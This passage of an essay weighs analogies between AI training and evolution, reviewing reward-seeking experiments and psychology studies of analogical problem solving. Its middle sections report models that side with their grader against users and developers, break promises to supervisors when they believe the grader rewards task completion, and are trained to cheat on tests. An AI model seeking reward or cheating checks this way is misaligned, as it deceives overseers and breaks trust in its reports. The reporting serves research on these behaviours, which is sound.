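Evolution and reinforcement learning also share an exact equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population. Each answer has a trait score *s*, such as 1 if it follows a hint in the question and 0 if it doesn't. An update makes some answers more likely and others less likely, and ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. If an answer's trait score can't change, the average trait level T changes by

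ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait gain probability at the expense of answers without it. Suppose half the answers follow the hint, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5, or 0.1, and the share that follows the hint rises from 50% to 60%. Biologists know this as the selection part of the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations.

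Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with about half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice sums, each with a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Training took 100 updates, each with 16 new sums. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model then followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

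The match is weaker evidence for the evolution analogy than one might hope, because the equation holds for any population whose proportions change, including pebbles that waves sort on a beach. Calculating ω also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the estimates account for a change but don't predict it.

The experiment bears on the row for liking ice cream, where a habit that went along with good scores persists when it no longer helps. But it doesn't separate the mappings, because someone who compares training with a person's lifetime would also expect the model to copy suggestions. A model that can't do a sum has a 25% chance of guessing the answer from four options, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing. The study's biological example has a similar problem. Male widowbirds whose tails a researcher had lengthened had more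 success in mating, but the study treats the long tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it.

### Evolving the starting point

One objection to the evolution analogy was that natural selection produces a genome, which is a starting point for learning, while gradient descent adjusts the finished product. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2026 preprint in the journal eLife, describes an experiment that combines selection with gradient descent. Each network starts with inherited weights and learns a task by gradient descent. Its fitness is how well it performs after learning, and the fittest networks pass on weights with random noise added. As one reviewer understood it, only three networks from each population became parents.

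After 4,000 generations, the networks still did badly at the task with their normal amount of learning, but learned it perfectly with somewhat more. The reviewer found the two results hard to reconcile and wondered whether the outcome depended entirely on having 200 learning steps instead of 100.

If the result holds up, it bears on the row that pairs the learner in the source with the learner in AI. Selection improved the networks' readiness to learn without improving what they could do after a short period of learning. Pretraining might do something similar if the mapping treats a context as a lifetime, so a model could look unremarkable in short tests and behave quite differently in long tasks. The networks only classified things, though, so the experiment doesn't bear on any row about aims.

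The main objection is that the experiment lacks a control without selection. One reviewer suggested a process that trains a network briefly, adds noise and repeats. That control makes sense if parents pass on the weights they have learned. The other reviewer understood that parents pass on only the weights they started with, in which case choosing parents at random would be a better control. That reviewer also complained that the method is close to one published in 2017, which uses gradient descent to find starting weights that learn quickly. The similarity weakens the preprint's claim to novelty but supports the row, because it means that selection isn't the only process that can produce readiness to learn.

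### Whose side a trained model takes

If fitness corresponds to the training score, the evolution analogy predicts that a model won't want a high score for its own sake, and people can now check this. Pope's comparison with within-lifetime learning leads to nearly the same prediction. On either mapping, a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards should have limited influence on its behaviour. (The grader is whatever assigns the score.)

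The full paper on this work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports an experiment that changes those beliefs. The researchers continue a model's training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, written as though a claim about what its grader likes were true. They can't just tell the model the claim, because it may take the statement for a test. One copy of the model learns that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy learns the reverse. The difference in how the copies behave shows whose preference the model follows.

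This two-sided design replaced a simpler one that failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models often generalized it to everyone else, so the results were much the same whichever party the documents were about.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between two other parties, there was comparatively little change. Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task:

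| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the 9% case, the documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the late model was being honest despite what its developers supposedly wanted. Without any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case.

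This counts against the prediction that a model won't care about its score, at least in this run. The critical difference may be the one Hubinger and colleagues suggested, since a language model has read a great deal about graders and rewards, while early humans knew nothing about genes. But the result doesn't show that the analogy was too pessimistic. Developers want the promise kept, and a model that keeps it only when it thinks the grader is looking for honesty doesn't have the aim they hoped for. The worry therefore survives if fitness corresponds to the developers' hopes, even though the prediction fails if fitness corresponds to the score.

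The finding may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The row should therefore list results by model, with a positive result for the late stages of this o3 run and a negative one so far for Olmo 3. The experiment also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose.

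Such differences between models might come from how varied their training was. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework leads to the similar prediction that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A shortcut that works in one environment out of a hundred is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them.

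This prediction separates two views of what training produces, though not all four mappings. Soares expects a model to care about odd and specific correlates of its training signal, and Pope expects it to value the particular things that training rewarded. On both accounts, more varied training should give a model a larger collection of tastes. On the other view, it should give the model one overriding interest in the grader. Researchers could train several copies of a model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of task types, then measure the grader gap in each. If the gap grows with variety, both biological mappings have left out something important. If it doesn't, we still won't know whether Soares or Pope is right, since both expect tastes of some kind.

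### Models built to fit the mapping

Researchers often create the condition they want to study. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. They also measured a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

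These models are good evidence that the measurement works. The cheating models also support a vertical relation in the AI column, namely that training a model to cheat on tests can make it more responsive to graders in general. But these models don't show that ordinary training produces models like them, because somebody chose what to train them on. The arithmetic experiment has the same limitation, because the researchers decided how often the suggestions would be right. The stages of the o3 run are better evidence about ordinary training, because nobody was training that model to side with its grader.

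A negative result in a built model can be more informative. If researchers train a model to meet every condition that a mapping requires and the predicted behaviour still doesn't appear, that is evidence against the causal row, provided the model really does meet those conditions. It would also count against the mapping for ordinary models, since they are unlikely to meet the conditions more fully.

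### Rows about systems that don't exist yet

Some rows can't be tested now, such as those from the story of Ev, which concerns AIs that keep learning while they work and that nobody supervises for long periods. An arguer can split a row like this in two. The first part covers what happens to present models in the nearest available conditions, such as a model that trains repeatedly on its own experience in a simulated company while nobody corrects it. The second covers what the future system adds, and stays neutral. It also helps to note which system would justify reopening the row, such as the first widely used one whose weights change as it works.

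A trend across existing models is, on its own, only weak evidence about the second part. Two stages of one training run are too few to determine a curve, and Olmo 3 shows that a different model may not follow the same one. The arguer should say how far they are extrapolating and what would have to stay the same for the trend to continue. They can't use what happened in evolution as grounds for marking the future row positive, because the mapping is meant to support that inference and so can't rely on it as evidence.

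## Whether writing out the correspondences helps, and when to drop the analogy

Writing out a mapping and testing its rows takes far more work than saying that AI is like a chimpanzee. The best evidence on whether the work is worthwhile comes from experiments on how people use analogies to solve problems. Many of these experiments use the same medical puzzle.

A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and can't operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. About one person in ten thinks of this without help.

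### Borrowing a solution from a story

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people could solve a problem by using a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to the fortress, but they are mined so that small groups can pass safely and a whole army would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time.

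In one experiment, 142 students worked on the puzzle. One group first read the fortress story. Another read about a general who moves his troops in the same way, but for a parade to impress a dictator. Both groups knew that their story might contain hints, and they could reread it.

| Story | Proposed converging rays | Average number of other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Fortress | 76% | 1.17 |
| Parade | 49% | 1.40 |
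| None | 8% | 2.12 |

The two stories describe the general's solution in nearly the same words, so the gap between 76% and 49% suggests that having similar problems helps too. But many students could use the parade story even though its problem was quite different. They seem to have taken the solution and ignored the rest. This did no harm, because converging rays are a good answer. Somebody who carries over a conclusion about AI in the same way has no guarantee that it is right.

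Another experiment shows that a bad idea can carry over. Students first had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Of those 24, ten then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading the rays out doesn't work, because the healthy tissue still receives the same treatment as the tumour. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including rejected ones, so we can't tell how many students thought it would work.

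Reading a good story also seemed to make students less likely to think of other ideas. Without a story, 28% of students suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2% of those who read the fortress story did. That may be harmless when someone already has the right answer, but with an open question about AI, it is a reason to write down other explanations before starting on the mapping.

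Even the fortress story doesn't match the puzzle perfectly. The mines threaten the army, whereas the rays are in no danger and do the damage themselves. The puzzle also includes nothing like the many roads that the general's solution depends on. Several students said the story's description of the roads as spokes on a wheel helped them. In a written mapping, the puzzle's cell in the row for the roads would be empty, and asking what belongs there comes close to solving the puzzle.

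A mapping can also be too abstract to be useful. In a version where the general learns that one road is open, a student concluded only that the general had extra information, and couldn't see how that would help the doctor. Another student matched the tumour to the fortress and the healthy tissue to the mined roads, and worked out that the doctor needed an open route, but didn't think of the oesophagus. From the mapping, she knew what to look for, but she still needed to know enough about the body to find it.

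### The first analogy that comes to mind

In these experiments, students knew that the story might help. Gick and Holyoak also had 27 students memorise the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, before they saw the puzzle. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 who got no hint did, although they remembered the fortress story just as well. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

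People tend to think of analogies that superficially resemble the problem in front of them. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, separated this resemblance from the similarity that matters to the solution. They wrote four versions of a story in which several weak beams from different directions are used to repair an expensive lightbulb. The beams were either lasers, which are a lot like X-rays, or ultrasound, which is less like them. A single strong beam was ruled out either because it would break the glass, much as strong rays would damage tissue, or because no machine could produce a strong enough one.

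| Version of the story | Solved the tumour puzzle without a hint | Solved it before or after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, glass would break | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, glass would break | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, the type of beam mattered about as much as the type of difficulty. Once students knew the story was relevant, the type of beam made almost no difference (68% for lasers and 64% for ultrasound), but the type of difficulty still mattered (78% and 54%). Only 15 or 16 students read each version, so the individual percentages are rough.

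Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary thinking, and one study found that people produce many more analogies when they are trying to persuade someone. But those people might have been inventing analogies rather than remembering them. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino that avoided this problem by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue for something in a situation analogous to one in a film. When the two situations looked alike, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when they didn't.

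Appearances are an especially poor guide when choosing an analogy for AI, even though things that look alike often work alike. A chatbot easily reminds people of a person because it writes fluent sentences in the first person, and a walking robot may remind them of an animal or a film villain. The resemblance may explain why the analogy came to mind, but it isn't evidence for the row that matters. Experts get better at recalling cases that share only a structure. Before relying on the first source they think of, an arguer should look for one that shares the proposed cause but looks quite different, and for one that looks similar but turned out differently.

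### Comparing cases and listing correspondences

According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), the best-established way to help people apply what they know to a new case is to have them compare two analogous examples while learning. In a 1983 study by Gick and Holyoak, some students read two stories with the converging solution, such as the fortress story and one about putting out a fire from several sides. Others read one of these and an unrelated story. All of them summarized each story and explained how the two were alike. Those who read two analogous stories solved the tumour puzzle more often, both before and after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) add that students who described the similarity better were more likely to solve it. Gentner cites a 1999 study of negotiators by Loewenstein and colleagues as further evidence that comparing cases makes their shared structure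 easier to use.

The difference between the two groups in the 1983 experiment shows that having two examples with the same structure helps. Both groups had to write about similarities, so comparing them doesn't test whether writing helps. And students who described the similarity well may just have been better at solving puzzles.

The experiments in *Learning by Analogical Bootstrapping* (2001), by Kurtz, Miao and Gentner, are closer to what someone does when filling in a mapping. People read two scenarios with the same causal structure. Comparing them improved people's understanding of that structure only when the comparison was intensive. People did best when asked to interpret the scenarios together and list which elements corresponded. This is fairly good evidence that listing correspondences can help people see a shared causal structure. It doesn't show that the list would help them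 notice when there is none, which is at least as important in arguments about AI.

None of these studies tested arguments about AI. The researchers chose the materials and knew the right answers, whereas people who compare AI training with evolution are still working out how much structure the two share. A direct test would give two groups the same AI analogy and a description of the target that includes a critical difference from the source. One group would fill in a table of correspondences, and the other would spend the same amount of time writing about the analogy in prose. If the first group noticed the difference no more often than the second, the table would have little advantage over prose.

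### Asking a language model for the mapping

A language model can draft a mapping quickly, but researchers have disagreed about how well such models reason by analogy. As Gentner recounts, a 2023 study by Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did quite well on a set of analogy problems that people also attempted. The next year, Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on similar problems that weren't in the models' training data. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

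Many tests also measure something much simpler than a causal mapping. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, note that common benchmarks include analogies such as *member* is to *members* as *fact* is to *facts*. People can complete these without knowing what the words mean, just as they can turn the invented verb *zoop* into *zooping* after seeing *try* become *trying*. Other puzzles have more than one defensible answer. If *abc* becomes *abd*, then *lmn* might become *lmo*, but *lmd* also follows if the rule is to replace the last letter with *d*.

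Petersen and colleagues compare a model's training data to the memory from which a person retrieves analogies. A model asked for AI analogies may therefore just repeat the popular ones. It is probably more useful to give the model a finished causal row and ask for real cases where the same cause was present but the outcome differed. The user can then check whether those cases exist and whether the model described them correctly.

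### Three collections of AI analogies

People have also collected AI analogies so that others can choose among them. These collections tend to leave out the causal relation, and three of them have no column for it.

The Analogy Bank for AI Safety records each analogy in the form "A is like B in that C", along with arguments for and against it. Its explanatory post says that such an analogy argues that C is true of A because C is true of B and A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways. For example, cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, so governments should regulate AI too. A critic might reply that cigarettes are addictive. The defender could answer that governments may regulate anything that exposes people to risks they can't meaningfully consent to, and that addiction is only one example. The post recognises that the defender now has a reason that applies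 directly to AI and no longer needs the comparison with cigarettes.

The bank has no entries for differences. Its editor also scrutinises analogies that express scepticism about AI risk more closely than others, having found many of them poor. This makes the bank unsuitable for estimating how often things like AI turn out to be dangerous, though it may be reasonable for a collection meant to help people explain the risk.

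A second collection, on the same forum, compares AI with aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear fission and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. It covers differences much better, since each entry lists several. It includes a warning that no precedent closely matches AI on the 50 or more dimensions that matter to governance. That is probably true, but a particular conclusion usually depends on only a few of those dimensions.

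The entry for electricity shows how stating a causal relation helps a reader see which difference matters and why. According to the entry, electrification caused little worry about mass unemployment because factories were replacing one artificial source of power with another, not replacing workers. It therefore recommends the Industrial Revolution as a better source for conclusions about jobs. The entry also says that AI services often have a free tier and electricity doesn't, but it doesn't connect that difference to a particular conclusion.

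The third collection is the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas that covers 55 analogies. For each, it lists the issues the comparison brings to policymakers' attention. For example, calling AI an animal raises questions about legal liability and protection from abuse, while calling it an evolutionary process draws attention to unpredictable results. The choice of comparison can affect an audience. The review cites a 2011 study in which people favoured law-and-order policies more strongly when a text called crime a "beast" rather than a "virus", though a majority favoured them either way.

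Maas writes that in some sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a label, but a candidate inference can be false. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists' lawyers have called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of the images they learned from. Others reply that the programs don't store such copies. Settling this requires examining the programs, whether or not anyone compares them to collage tools.

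### The case for arguing directly

Barnett would replace most AI analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He complained that the chimpanzee seemed to be a selective choice. More generally, he objects that a vivid comparison can give listeners a detailed picture of how AI will behave, even when the speaker never says the picture is accurate, so they may accept details that nobody has argued for. He also thinks people who worry about AI risk are quick to criticize comparisons of AI to a toaster or Google Maps but examine their own analogies less strictly.

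Barnett instead expects AI systems to learn from human data and do largely human jobs, and people to inspect them and choose which ones to use. He thinks regulation will increase and progress will probably be gradual. He calls this a relatively simple extension of existing trends.

One critic replied that extending a trend is also a kind of comparison, and that Barnett hadn't given an explicit model to justify his. The critic asked why a gradual continuation should be a more natural assumption than a sudden break. This is a fair point, but extending a trend in AI is the better comparison because it at least starts with observations of AI. Someone who starts with chimpanzees also has to show that AI resembles them in the relevant way.

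But Barnett's picture contains the same open row as the chimpanzee analogy, the one on inherited impulses. He expects engineering to determine directly how AI systems behave, but we don't yet know whether training reliably gives developers the behaviour they want, including in situations they haven't tested. Leaving out the animals makes it easier to see that only evidence about training can answer this question.

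Another reply is that analogies help people find their disagreements quickly, because they compress many assumptions into a few words. For example, comparing the chimpanzee with the golden retriever quickly leads to breeding. But this works only if people ask why the two cases differ. Otherwise they can keep exchanging animal analogies indefinitely. A rule of thumb from a related discussion is to answer an analogy briefly with a counter-analogy, then discuss how each one resembles the case in question. Under the same rule, analogies are weaker evidence than explicit models and uncontroversial reference classes.

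Analogies also help people who know little about a subject. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* reports experiments in which people answered questions about basic facts more accurately after a literal explanation, but did better on questions that required inference after an analogical one. In the experiment that looked at individual differences, this pattern was strongest among science novices. The researchers could choose analogies that led to correct inferences because the scientific concepts were already established. Nobody can do that reliably for future AI, and a listener who readily draws inferences will draw wrong ones too.

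Another of Barnett's readers suggested a sensible compromise, which is to present two plausible analogies that support different conclusions and say which is better, or where AI falls between them. This might also keep a single vivid source from crowding out other ideas, although the experiments above didn't test that.

### Keeping, narrowing or dropping an analogy

A quick way to test whether an argument needs its analogy is to delete the source column and see what is lost. The argument that a low loss doesn't show how a model will behave in other situations is just as strong without evolution, so anyone who makes it can ignore disputes about human fitness. If deleting the column removes evidence that we can't yet get from AI, the analogy still supports the argument, and the person making it should say what that evidence is.

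An analogy is worth keeping as an argument when its causal row has evidence on the source side and nobody knows of a critical difference. How much it can support still depends on the purpose the arguer wrote down in step 1.

When a difference defeats only some of an analogy's conclusions, it is better to narrow the analogy than to drop it. For example, evolution can still support the weak conclusion about goals, even if Pope is right that it provides almost no evidence about sudden jumps in AI's abilities. Whoever narrows an analogy should state the new conclusion in full, because "it's like evolution" will remind listeners of the broader claim, including the parts the speaker has given up.

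An arguer should drop the analogy in any of these situations:

- **There is still no cause in the causal row.** A word like "alien" or "powerful" doesn't count as one.
- **A critical difference defeats the only conclusion at issue.** Adding more similarities doesn't repair this. The arguer needs either a different explanation of the source that doesn't use the missing feature, or a different argument.
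- **Direct evidence has answered the question.** If experiments show whether a particular model changes its behaviour to please its grader, there is no reason to infer the answer for that model from how people feel about fitness.
- **The known rows fit two sources with opposite outcomes.** The chimpanzee and the retriever are one such pair. The research should go into the row where the two sources differ.
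- **The discussion has become about the source.** If people who set out to discuss AI regulation are arguing about what smokers cost the health system, it is time to return to the reason for regulating AI and argue for that.
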